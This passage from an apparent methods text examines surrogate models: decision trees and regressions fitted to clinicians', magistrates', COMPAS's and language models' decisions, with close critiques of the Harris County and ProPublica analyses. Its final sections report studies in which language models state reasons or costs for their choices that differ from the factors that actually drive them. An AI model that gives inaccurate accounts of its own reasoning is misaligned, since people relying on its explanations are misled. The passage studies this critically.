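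Lesia Semenova and colleagues developed the argument with the *Rashomon ratio*, the share of all possible models that perform almost as well as the best. If researchers can estimate this ratio before they look for a simple and accurate model, they can judge whether one is likely to exist. The ratio seems to have been high in the pneumonia project, because eight very different models had almost the same error rates.

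Crook and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones usually contain simple models. The conclusion in the example above depends entirely on the assumption that good models are a random sample. If a task can only be done well by combining thousands of inputs, there may be many good models, none of them simple.

They add that a model of a readable type is not always readable, since a decision tree can grow too large for anyone to follow. Even when a good simple model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so it may take impractically long on a large dataset. They therefore describe the trade-off as between performance, explainability and development time. A team with more time can often improve both performance and explainability, but this applies equally to a team that spends the time studying an opaque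 model.

Crook and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from images and text. Researchers spent decades designing inputs by hand for these tasks and never matched the performance of deep networks, which learn their own inputs from pixels or pieces of words. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily, but they can't write down how they do it in terms of pixels or pieces of words. Even if they could describe some of the useful patterns, there might be too many to program one at a time. Crook and colleagues think large language models improved with size because they picked up subtle dependencies of this kind.

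The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because most of the high-stakes decisions that worry Rudin use tables in which every column already has a meaning. For such tables, the evidence mostly supports a moderate version of Rudin's claim. Readable models with only seven elements matched or beat the opaque ones on 28 of the benchmark's 90 datasets and came close on many of the others. But they did much worse on a few, and no one can tell from the general argument whether a new dataset will be one of these. For a system that works with images or text, a readable replacement is much less likely to exist, and a surrogate will usually match the system's outputs less closely.

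### Weighing disagreement against size

The amount of disagreement worth accepting depends on how much an analyst values a smaller model. The expression from Vidal and Ferry makes this explicit. In its simplest form, the analyst chooses the surrogate with the lowest value of

disagreement + λ × size

where disagreement is the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the system differ. The number λ is the extra disagreement the analyst would accept to make the surrogate one unit smaller.

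Suppose an analyst has three surrogates for the same system: five rules that disagree with it on 15% of decisions, a regression with eight coefficients that disagrees on 11%, and a network with 10,000 weights that disagrees on 1%. The table gives their totals for three values of λ:

| λ | Five rules | Eight coefficients | 10,000 weights | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 200.01 | rules |
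| 0.001 | 0.155 | 0.118 | 10.01 | coefficients |
| 0.000001 | 0.150005 | 0.110008 | 0.02 | network |

The rules and the coefficients tie when 0.15 + 5λ = 0.11 + 8λ, which gives λ = 0.04/3, or about 0.013. At this value, the analyst would accept one more wrong decision in every 75 to remove one unit. The rules are best above it. The coefficients and the network tie when 0.11 + 8λ = 0.01 + 10,000λ, which gives λ = 0.10/9,992, or about 0.00001. The network is best only below this value, where the analyst would accept less than one more wrong decision in 100,000 to remove one unit. The coefficients are best between the two values.

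All of this treats a rule, a coefficient and a weight as equal units, which is hard to defend because a rule can have several conditions. If each of the five rules has three, the rule summary contains 15 conditions. Measured in conditions instead of rules, the summary is both larger and less faithful than the regression, so it does worse than the regression at every value of λ. In the pneumonia project, the average rule set was about a third as large as the network by number of rules (204 against 600), but about four-fifths as large by number of conditions.

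Some coefficients are also harder to use than others. A whole number between −3 and 3 is easier to remember and add than 0.8473, but both count as one coefficient. In the experiment by Bin Rawshan and colleagues, people did better with a tree on some tasks and with coefficients on others, so how hard a rule is to use compared with a coefficient also depends on the reader's task.

The penalty for size is hardest to set for weights, because nobody reads a network one weight at a time. Doubling their number from 10,000 to 20,000 doubles the penalty in the formula but hardly makes the network less readable. If the analyst counts a weight as a hundredth of a coefficient, the network's size falls from 10,000 to 100 and it scores best for any λ below about 0.001, a threshold more than 100 times as high as before. Size was also a poor guide to readability in the pneumonia project. The nearest-neighbour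 model there contained 620,362 numbers, about 1,000 times as many as the project's neural network, but a doctor could explain any of its predictions by saying how many of the 400 most similar patients had died.

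## Surrogates fitted to records of real decisions

A random forest always gives the same output for the same input, but people sometimes decide the same case differently on different days. A surrogate for a person will therefore mispredict some decisions even if it captures the person's policy perfectly. Psychologists had been fitting linear regressions to experts' judgements for about ten years when *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested whether such a regression could be more accurate than the expert it copied.

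Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated how psychotic each of 861 psychiatric patients seemed, going by 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted one regression to each clinician's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 surrogates matched the diagnoses better than the clinicians did. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical surrogate's predictions had one of 0.31. Goldberg explains the difference with two formulas:

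clinician's accuracy = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

surrogate's accuracy = G·Rₑ

All the terms are correlations, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect match:

- Rₑ (0.46) is how well the best possible linear formula predicts the diagnoses;
- G (0.68) is how closely the surrogate agrees with that best formula;
- Rₛ (0.77) is how closely the surrogate agrees with the clinician;
- C (0.08) is how closely the parts of the ratings and the diagnoses that the linear formulas miss agree with each other.

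The surrogate's accuracy is 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The clinician's departures from the formula reduce this to 0.24 but add back about 0.05, because some of them reflect real patterns that a linear formula can't express. So decisions that a surrogate fails to predict are not necessarily random mistakes.

Goldberg recommended such models for making predictions, but thought that researchers had probably been wrong to use them to explain how clinicians combine information.

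Dhami and Ayton (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, instead described English magistrates' bail decisions with short sequences of rules. Dhami's (2001) doctoral thesis reports an experiment in which 81 magistrates each decided 27 invented cases. The rule sequence starts with the most predictive fact about the defendant, such as the seriousness of the offence. If that fact has a value for which the magistrate tends to be strict, the sequence predicts a strict decision, which means custody or bail with conditions. Otherwise it moves on to the next fact, and if none of the facts it checks has such a value, it predicts unconditional bail. For three quarters of the magistrates, the best version used only one fact.

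Dhami compared these rules with a weighted sum of all nine facts and with a simple count of the facts that pointed towards a strict decision:

| Description | Match on the 27 cases used for fitting | Match on seven new cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rule sequence | 74% | 66% |
| Weighted sum | 74% | 59% |
| Simple count | 69% | 63% |

The rules did best on average, but for 57 of the 81 magistrates, the description that best fitted the first 27 decisions was not the one that best fitted the seven new ones. Bröder (2002), in *Bailing and jailing the unknown way*, applied Dhami and Ayton's procedure to simulated decisions and showed that conclusions drawn from it about how people decide were not valid. *On the complexity of traffic judges decisions* also did not reproduce a later finding by Dhami that the rules fitted bail decisions better than a weighted sum, although the rules fitted almost as well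 and used far fewer facts. These results suggest that one or two rules can predict a magistrate's decisions about as well as a weighted sum, but they do not show which of them, if either, resembles the magistrate's reasoning.

### Bail decisions in Harris County

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county releases most people arrested for misdemeanours without a hearing. The others, such as people accused of domestic violence or of a new offence while awaiting trial, go before a magistrate. The magistrate can grant a *personal bond*, which lets the person leave without paying up front, or set a *secured bond*, which requires money.

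The researchers had 22,361 usable cases from 2020 to 2025 and studied 21 magistrates. The inputs included the defendant's age, charges, earlier warrants and criminal record. They built the surrogates in three steps:

1. For each magistrate, they listed every decision tree with at most five questions in a row that scored within 1% of the best one. This Rashomon set had 7 trees for one magistrate and 1,188 for another.
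2. They set aside every case that none of the magistrate's trees predicted correctly. These made up about 18% of all cases, and between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's.
3. They fitted one new tree to the magistrate's remaining cases, again with at most five questions in a row.

The new trees matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues conclude that the magistrates mostly behave like algorithms, by which they mean simple formulas or a few understandable rules.

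### The effect of removing cases

Removing the cases that no tree predicts correctly raises the trees' fidelity even if the trees and the magistrate's decisions stay the same. Suppose a magistrate has decided 100 cases and two near-best trees each match 70 of the decisions. The trees make the same prediction in 90 cases and are right in 65 of them. In the other ten, each tree is right five times. Removing the 25 cases that both trees got wrong leaves 75, and each tree still matches 70 of them, so its fidelity rises from 70% to 93%.

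Before the removal, the best tree for each magistrate matched between 61% and 99% of decisions, with a median of 78%. Only 4 of the 21 magistrates reached 85%. Manchanda and colleagues give exact figures after removal for four magistrates:

| Magistrate | Trees in the set | Match before removal | Match after removal | Balanced accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,188 | 78% | 84% | 82% |
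| 2 | 612 | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| 4 | 40 | 66% | 92% | 93% |
| 16 | 338 | 83% | 92% | 93% |

Magistrate 4 went from one of the least predictable magistrates to one of the most predictable, and the size of the set of trees may be part of the reason. If the set contained only one tree, the procedure would remove all of that tree's errors, and the tree would match 100% of the remaining cases. A large and varied set is more likely to contain a tree that gets a given case right, so the procedure removes fewer cases. The share of cases removed therefore depends on the variety of the trees as well as on the magistrate.

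The improvement may also come partly from larger trees. Manchanda and colleagues cut the penalty for size from 0.005 to 0.001 when they refitted the trees, so an extra branch had to remove only a fifth as much error to be added. They don't report testing the new trees on cases left out of the fitting, but they say that magistrate 2's tree clearly fits chance details of the data, since its branches end in groups of fewer than 20 cases.

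The higher figures don't show how well a tree would predict a magistrate's next decision, because the procedure can't determine whether to remove a case until the decision has been made. If a tree matches 85% of the 82% of cases that remain and none of the removed cases, it matches only about 70% of the total. The figures from before the removal are a better guide to new cases, but even they may be too high, because the trees were scored on the cases they were fitted to.

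Plain accuracy can also mislead because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of the cases. A surrogate that always predicted refusal would be right that often, but its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on refusals and on grants, would be only 50%. In the table, the refitted trees' balanced accuracy is within about two percentage points of their plain accuracy, so they predict both kinds of decision. But balanced accuracy doesn't correct for the removal, which deletes errors on both refusals and grants.

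For the trees from before the removal, the paper reports only a figure it calls accuracy, with a median of 78%. If this is plain accuracy, it is lower than a surrogate would get by always predicting refusal. The trees could still be useful, because the researchers trained them to give both outcomes equal weight, which usually lowers plain accuracy when one outcome is much more common. Their balanced accuracy would show more clearly how much of the magistrates' behaviour simple rules can capture.

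### Reading the excluded cases

Manchanda and colleagues defend the removal by arguing that the excluded cases reflect gaps in the data. They read the court forms for 100 of them and found an explanation for every one:

- Some forms contained errors. On one, someone had ticked the boxes for both types of bond.
- Some magistrates knew about events outside the county. One defendant had missed a court date because of being in custody elsewhere.
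- Some hearings brought out details that the database has no field for. In two family assault cases with similar records, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other, where the violence was much worse.

If the 100 cases were a random sample, at least 97% of the excluded cases probably have an explanation of this kind. This is good evidence that the magistrates were not simply deciding at random. But the researchers do not report reading a similar sample of the cases they kept. Most hearings probably bring out some detail that the database omits, so finding one in an excluded case does not prove that it changed the decision. Magistrates may also have written the reasons on the forms to justify decisions they had already made, and the county requires them to give reasons only when they set a secured bond.

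Even if all the explanations are correct, they justify removing only some of the cases. A form with the wrong box ticked misstates the decision, so a surrogate should not have to match it. But a magistrate who refuses a personal bond because of a brutal assault is applying a policy, and a tree that can't take brutality into account describes that policy incompletely. Manchanda and colleagues reply that keeping such cases could lead a model to attribute the influence of unrecorded facts to recorded ones. That risk is real, but removing the cases hides how often unrecorded facts change the outcome.

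### Consistency within and between magistrates

The same study measured how often similar cases had the same outcome. For each pair of magistrates, the researchers drew about 1,000 cases decided by one of them. They matched each case with a similar one from the same magistrate and a similar one from the other, giving extra weight to important facts such as age and type of offence. Similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but about 55% when different magistrates did.

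Manchanda and colleagues describe 55% as close to random guessing, but the agreement expected by chance depends on how common each outcome is. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of personal bonds at random would agree 71% of the time. Chance agreement would be 50% if half of the sampled cases were grants, but the paper doesn't say whether they were. The gap between 76% and 55% is easier to interpret than either figure alone. It suggests that a defendant's chances depend on the magistrate, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

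The researchers had already excluded the cases where magistrates departed from their usual patterns, which probably makes each magistrate look more consistent. The magistrates also saw slightly different mixes of cases. A program that predicted the magistrate from the facts of a case had a balanced accuracy of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for random guessing. Two cases that look similar in the database may also differ in ways that nobody recorded.

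Dhami's experiment avoids these problems because every English magistrate in it decided the same cases. On average, 31% of them disagreed with the most common decision on a case. When seven cases reappeared under different names, only 29 of the 81 magistrates repeated their earlier decision on all seven. The magistrates therefore disagreed with each other, and often with their own earlier decisions, even when they had identical information. However, the cases were hypothetical and presented on paper.

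The Harris County study also looked for the kinds of cases on which particular magistrates disagree. For example, it reports that magistrates 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases where the defendant is 24 or younger. No case in the data had decisions from both magistrates, so this figure comes from comparing the predictions of the two sets of surrogate trees. Even the best tree for magistrate 4 had matched only 66% of that magistrate's decisions before the removal, so the magistrates themselves may disagree more or less often than the trees do.

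### Race in the COMPAS scores

Manchanda and colleagues also ranked the inputs by how much each magistrate's decisions seemed to depend on them. Age was among the top 15 for all 21 magistrates, and whether the defendant was African American was among the top 15 for 12. The researchers suggest such rankings could uncover bias. However, a surrogate can rely on race when the system doesn't, which was Rudin's objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

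ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicted whether COMPAS rated a defendant's risk as medium or high instead of low, using race, sex, age group, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge, and whether the defendant was arrested again within two years. The coefficient for being black, compared with being white, was 0.477. ProPublica's news story said the test had "isolated the effect of race" and that black defendants were 45% more likely to be predicted to reoffend.

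The 45% figure applies to only one kind of defendant. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who has no earlier offences, faces a felony charge and is not arrested again, the regression gives log-odds of −1.526, or a 17.9% chance of a higher score. For a black man with the same record, the log-odds are −1.049 and the chance is 25.9%, which is 45% higher. If both men are instead under 25 and have five earlier offences, the chances are 75.5% and 83.3%, so the black man's is only 10% higher in relative terms.

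Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, dispute that this coefficient shows how COMPAS treats race. The formula that COMPAS's maker published for the violence score has no term for race. It adds up the defendant's age, the age at first arrest, and several scales based on a questionnaire and criminal records. According to the maker's documents, age has a linear effect, but Rudin and colleagues found signs that it does not.

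Their argument uses the lowest scores at each age. Age and age at first arrest are the only inputs that can lower a score. Someone arrested for the first time, with nothing else to raise their score, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. If the effect of age were linear, these lowest scores would lie on a straight line. In the Broward data, the lowest scores for general reoffending fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

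A small invented example shows why a curve matters. Suppose a program gives 9 points to anyone aged 20, 5 points to anyone aged 30 and 4 points to anyone aged 40, and ignores everything else. In the available records, everyone from group A is 20 or 40 and everyone from group B is 30. An analyst who assumes that age has a straight-line effect will get this surrogate:

score = 12.5 − 0.25 × age + 1.5 if the person is in group A

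This surrogate correctly gives 9, 5 and 4 points to the three kinds of people in the records. But it adds 1.5 points for being in group A, although the program ignores group membership. The straight line through group A's scores passes through 6.5 at age 30, where the real score is 5, and the surrogate attributes the difference to group membership. The score of a 30-year-old in group A would reveal the mistake, but the records contain no such person.

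Rudin and colleagues say ProPublica made this kind of mistake by assuming a straight-line effect of age, but ProPublica's published table does not support that description, because it divides defendants into three age groups: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. These groups allow for some curvature but ignore age differences within each group. The median age at assessment was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants, both in the middle group. On the curve Rudin and colleagues reconstructed, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points higher than a 33-year-old with the same record. A regression that leaves out this difference may attribute part of it to race. The criticism therefore still applies in a weaker form, but it is unclear how much of the 0.477 is explained by age differences within the groups.

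Rudin and colleagues also subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.572 to 0.562 for a linear model and from 0.520 to 0.506 for a more flexible one. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This test has limits. If other inputs are correlated with race, a model can predict the score without using race even when the score depends on something related to it. All the models also left much of the score unexplained. The COMPAS questionnaire supplies 137 facts, but the researchers had none of the 12 answers about work and education or the 10 about drugs and alcohol. Answers to such questions, including one about how hard it is for the person to find a job above the minimum wage, could differ by race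 and affect the score. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could check the reconstruction.

ProPublica also compared COMPAS's error rates without using a surrogate, so the criticism of its regression does not refute its finding that the errors fall unequally. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had given a medium or high score to 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who were arrested again, it had given a low score to 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or younger, also wrongly flags black defendants more often, by about 10 percentage points. A gap can therefore arise without any use of race. But the gap for COMPAS is about twice as large, and people wrongly rated as high-risk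 may suffer the consequences whatever caused the gap.

### What records leave out

The COMPAS and Harris County studies both lack facts that affected the decisions. As with age in the Newcastle smoking data, a missing fact can distort the apparent effect of a recorded one. Suppose a magistrate refuses a personal bond whenever the victim was badly hurt, and never otherwise. If victims were badly hurt in 60% of the cases with young defendants and 30% of those with older ones, but the database doesn't record injuries, a surrogate will show that the magistrate refuses young defendants twice as often. That describes the record correctly, but it doesn't mean the magistrate cares about age. Adding more cases without injury data would not reveal the error. The county could fix it by recording injuries, and Manchanda and colleagues suggest consistently recording the severity of the crime.

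Goldberg's data had less of this problem, because the clinicians rated questionnaire profiles and the regressions used the same 11 scores. When a surrogate failed to match a clinician, the clinician was either inconsistent or following a pattern that a linear formula could not express. With court records, the mismatch could also be due to something said at the hearing.

Records also contain only the cases that came up, and often only some of those. Manchanda and colleagues left out cases in which court staff had already found the defendant eligible for release and the magistrate agreed on paper, which cut their data from 64,803 cases to 30,159. This was reasonable because those decisions were partly the staff's, but the resulting surrogates describe only what magistrates do at full hearings. A tree will still produce a prediction for someone who would never have reached a hearing, and the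 data can't be used to check whether it is right.

Researchers can fill such gaps by inventing cases, as Dhami did, but people will decide only a limited number. The nine facts in that experiment could be combined in 7,776 ways. In a pilot study, law students were willing to decide at most about 40 cases, so Dhami chose 27 combinations that kept the facts uncorrelated. These were enough to estimate the separate effect of each fact, but too few to show how the effect of one fact depends on the others.

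## Experiments fitting logistic regression to language models' choices

The law students in Dhami's pilot study decided about 40 cases each, but a language model can decide thousands. An experimenter can therefore invent every case and vary each fact independently of the others. The model's only input is the text it is given, so nothing like an unrecorded remark at a court hearing can affect its decision.

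The experimenter can also ask a model the same question repeatedly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) had each model decide every clinical case ten times and each of 25 physicians decide it once. A model that picks one treatment in six of ten tries is close to undecided, but a physician's single answer can't show whether the physician was sure or undecided. Another option is to delete one fact from a case and ask the model again, which would not work with a magistrate who remembers the case.

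Some of these experiments copy earlier ones with people. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of 10,000 pairs of invented immigrants, using the same nine attributes as an earlier experiment, and asked which immigrant in each pair the United States should admit. People were 28.7% less likely to choose an applicant who had once entered the country illegally, and GPT-3.5 was 34.7% less likely. GPT-4 rejected such applicants almost every time.

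### Choices between options with four attributes

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested whether the reason a model gives for a choice matches the reason that a regression infers from its other choices. The models chose between two drugs, two public policies or two pieces of software. Each option had four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. For drugs, the attributes were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option beat the other on at least one attribute, so every choice involved a trade-off.

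Each theme had 400 pairs for fitting the regression and 100 for testing it. Every pair appeared in four versions, with two orders of attributes and with the labels A and B both ways round. The models answered each version three times, which gave 4,800 answers for fitting and 1,200 for testing. Freedman and Toni used GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each in one setting with more reasoning and one with less. For each theme and each of these eight settings, they fitted a separate regression:

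log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is A's level on one attribute minus B's, where low counts as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. The constant β₀ allows for a general preference for whichever option has the label A. Multiplying each difference by its coefficient gives that attribute's contribution. Freedman and Toni call the attribute that contributes most to the predicted choice its *driver*. Here is an example with invented coefficients and β₀ = 0:

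| Attribute | Coefficient | Drug A | Drug B | Difference | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1.4 | medium | high | −1 | −1.4 |
| Safety | 1.0 | high | low | 2 | 2.0 |
| Durability | 0.6 | medium | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Adherence | 0.5 | high | medium | 1 | 0.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.1, which gives drug A a 75% chance of being chosen. Safety contributes the most, even though efficacy has the largest coefficient, because the drugs differ more in safety.

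On the test pairs, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. A rule that gives all four attributes equal weight predicted 69.2%, and a rule that picks the option with more advantages predicted 63.4%. The counting rule did worse partly because it always picks A when the options tie. If the levels were drawn at random, about 36% of the pairs would be ties.

The regressions may predict the models' choices nearly as well as any such surrogate could, because the models were inconsistent. Two answers to versions of the same pair agreed only 73% of the time on average. If a model picks its usual winner in a share q of its answers, two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.73 when q is 0.84. A surrogate that predicts the same winner for every version of a pair could therefore match at most about 84% of the answers.

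### When the stated reason differs from the fitted one

Each model made its choice and, in the same answer, named one attribute as the most important. That attribute was the regression's driver in 61.0% of cases. The figure was almost the same, 61.3%, when Freedman and Toni instead asked the model in a new conversation to score how decisive each attribute was. The models weren't naming attributes at random, because when the researchers replaced the drugs' durability with an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

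The 61% agreement partly reflects the regression's own mistakes. Its driver always favours the option it predicts, so if it predicts A and the model picks B, the model can't match the driver by naming an advantage of B. If all the matches came from the 80.4% of choices that the regression predicted correctly, the agreement on those choices was about 76%. But some of these matches were almost automatic, because with random levels each option would be better on exactly one attribute in 24% of the pairs, leaving only one sensible reason to name.

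A more direct test is to change the attributes and see whether the choice changes. Freedman and Toni did this with GPT-5-mini on drugs, Qwen3-14B on policies and Ministral-3-14B on software. For this test, they defined the driver as the attribute that contributed most to the option the model had actually chosen. It differed from the stated attribute in 314 cases. The table shows how often each change to the prompt reversed the choice in those cases:

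| Change to the prompt | Regression's attribute | Model's stated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | 59.2% | 36.0% |
| Set it to medium for both options | 59.6% | 30.6% |

When the two disagreed, the regression better predicted what would change the model's choice. The models were so inconsistent that some choices would probably have changed even without an edit, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either figure alone.

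### Stated and fitted weights in credit decisions

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) fitted regressions to decisions about real loan files instead of invented options. DeepSeek-v3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small versions of GPT-5.4 rated 1,000 applicants from the German Credit dataset as good or bad risks. The analysis used 600 of these applicants, half rated good in the original records and half rated bad.

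The regressions predicted the models' decisions well, with an AUC of at least 0.90, compared with 0.78 for a regression fitted to the original ratings. But the coefficients fitted to the models' decisions differed greatly from those fitted to the original ratings. The *cosine similarity* between two sets of coefficients is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it ranged from −0.25 to 0.06.

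The models also labelled how important each fact was. Claude rated being a foreign worker as highly important in 56.8% of cases. Weller and Barkett contrast this with the fitted coefficients, which they say show the models giving protected attributes too little weight compared with the original ratings. The models' average for foreign workers was indeed lower, at 0.11 compared with 0.13 for the original ratings. But Claude's own figure was 0.15, not far below the models' average of 0.18 for the applicant's checking account status, an ordinary risk factor.

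Claude's figure fell to 0.03 when the prompt described how the original ratings weighted each fact. The stated importance clearly conflicts with 0.03, but not with 0.15. The facts in the files are correlated because the files describe real people, and this makes each coefficient less certain than in an experiment with independent inputs.

### Self-reported costs in medical diagnosis

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied how models weigh different kinds of mistakes. Their four diagnosis tasks covered heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. In one conversation, a model estimated the probability that a patient had the illness. In another, it diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

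From these answers, Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that the model seemed to assign to a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral, using a *multinomial logit*, which extends logistic regression to more than two options. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a missed illness 6 and a deferral 0.5, and a patient has a 20% chance of being ill. Diagnosing the illness has an expected cost of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected cost of 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so deferring has the lowest expected cost, at 0.5. If a missed illness cost only 2, ruling it out would have an expected cost of 0.4 and become the best option.

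The researchers also asked the models directly what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the decision that the model actually made:

| Model | Self-reported costs | Fitted costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% |

When the researchers asked about the costs for a specific patient, the self-reports matched between 28.0% and 60.4% of decisions. Llama's self-reports matched 60.4%, almost as many as its fitted costs did.

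The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions, but this probably matters little because the method estimates only three costs. A more serious problem is that some models deferred almost every time on some tasks. A deferral cost close to zero reproduces those decisions, but they provide little evidence of how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

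### Hiring scores for randomised candidates

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) at the freelance marketplace Malt varied the inputs independently. They created 10,800 profiles of software developers by combining different skills, experience, daily rates, reputations, names and other attributes. They matched each profile with 16 project descriptions, which gave 172,800 pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the chance of hiring for each pair three times on a ten-point scale.

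Because the output was a score instead of a yes/no decision, Hoffmann and colleagues used a linear regression. Its coefficients give the change in score compared with a strong reference candidate:

| Difference from the reference candidate | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Too little experience | −2.25 |
| No reputation on the platform | −1.2 |
| Very different technical skills | −0.7 |
| Wants remote work for an on-site project | −0.5 |
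| Bachelor's degree instead of a master's | −0.06 |
| Female name | +0.002 |
| Arabic-sounding name | +0.001 |

The last two figures were not statistically significant. The regression accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. A random forest, which can capture interactions, accounted for 93%, so Gemini's scores were close to a weighted sum.

But the near-zero coefficients for names hid small differences that partly cancelled out. Compared with candidates with European male names, those with Arabic-sounding names lost about 0.07 points less for having too little experience and about 0.07 points more for having no reputation. These differences barely affect how well the regression fits overall, because experience and reputation have much larger effects on the score.

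### When a coefficient is an average causal effect

In the hiring experiment, candidates with too little experience had the same mix of skills, rates and names as the other candidates, so the difference between the groups' average scores must be due to experience. The linear coefficient equals that difference. In experiments on choices, the equivalent of this difference is the *average marginal component effect*, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay the same.

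This average depends on which cases the experimenter includes. Suppose better safety raises a drug's chance of being chosen by 40 percentage points when the two drugs are equally effective, but has no effect otherwise. If the drugs are equally effective in a third of the pairs, the average effect is about 13 points, and if they are equally effective in every pair, it is 40. Both figures are correct, but neither necessarily applies to the drugs a hospital compares.

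The statistician David Freedman points out in *Randomization Does Not Justify Logistic Regression* (2008) that the logistic formula can be wrong even when the experimenter sets the inputs at random. Even if the formula is correct, its coefficient generally differs from the change in the log-odds of the average probability, a difference known as non-collapsibility.

The solution is to use the fitted regression to predict each case's probability twice, once with the attribute and once without it, and compare the two averages. In simulations with 5,000 subjects where the logistic formula was wrong, the true difference in log-odds was 0.939. The regression coefficient averaged 1.134, while the averaged predictions gave 0.937.

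Freedman and Toni's experiment excluded pairs in which one option had all the advantages, so its inputs were not fully independent. An option that was better on safety was more likely to be worse on something else. A simple comparison of averages would mix these effects, and the regression separates them correctly only if the inputs' contributions are additive.

Even a valid causal effect doesn't show how the network computes its decision. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had randomly assigned weights on five attributes. The weights recovered by logistic regressions on the model's choices had a correlation with the assigned weights of 0.82 early in training and 0.92 later. Over the same period, the correlation between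 the fitted weights and the model's own description of them rose from 0.25 to 0.83, although the researchers never trained it to describe them.

They then trained 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned to choose for the same character, and the fitted weights of both correlated at least 0.9 with the planted ones, but only one model could describe its weights accurately. In the models that could, the 38th of the 64 layers mattered most both for choosing and for describing the weights. In the others, the 38th layer still mattered most for describing the weights, but the 49th mattered most for choosing. Models with very similar coefficients thus relied on different parts of the network, a difference that could not be seen in the coefficients.

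### Close contests and the order of options

Many disagreements between stated and fitted reasons occur when two attributes contribute almost equally to a choice. If safety contributes 1.0 and efficacy 0.9, either would be a reasonable answer. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the two largest contributions to the chosen option. The stated attribute differed from the one with the largest contribution in 42.0% of cases in the quarter with the smallest gaps, and in 11.0% in the quarter with the largest gaps. The disagreements in the latter quarter are harder to explain as near ties.

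The position of the options also matters most when they are close in value. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) offered models pairs of investments and then swapped their positions. The models never chose the same position both times when one investment was clearly better, but they did in 14% of pairs where a higher return came with more risk and in 42% of pairs where the two investments had the same estimated value.

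The effect of position can be strong enough to override relevant differences. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four models compare stronger and weaker résumés. All four picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. Experimenters can show every pair in both orders, as Freedman and Toni did, so that position doesn't distort the comparison between attributes. But the coefficients then describe an average over both orders, and a company that shows each pair only once would get different decisions.

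Forced choices can also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer that they had no preference or that their choice depended on the situation. A model that must pick A or B can't give either answer, so its indifference looks like an inconsistent preference.

### Sensitivity to wording

Asking a model to explain its choice can change the choice. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) compared answers to questions about affordable housing with and without a request for an explanation. When Phi-4 had to explain itself before choosing, 29.7% of its answers differed from those it gave without explanation. When it explained itself after choosing, 20.6% differed, compared with 1.4% for Gemma 3. In Freedman and Toni's experiment, the models gave their choice and reason together, so the regressions describe how they choose when they must also give a reason.

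Seemingly neutral information can have a similar effect. When Yamin and colleagues added a model's own probability estimate to the prompt, the model deferred less often and the fitted costs changed. For GPT-5 with high reasoning, the share of decisions that matched the fitted costs rose from 74.6% to 100%. The costs that describe a model under one prompt may be wrong under another, even for the same patients.

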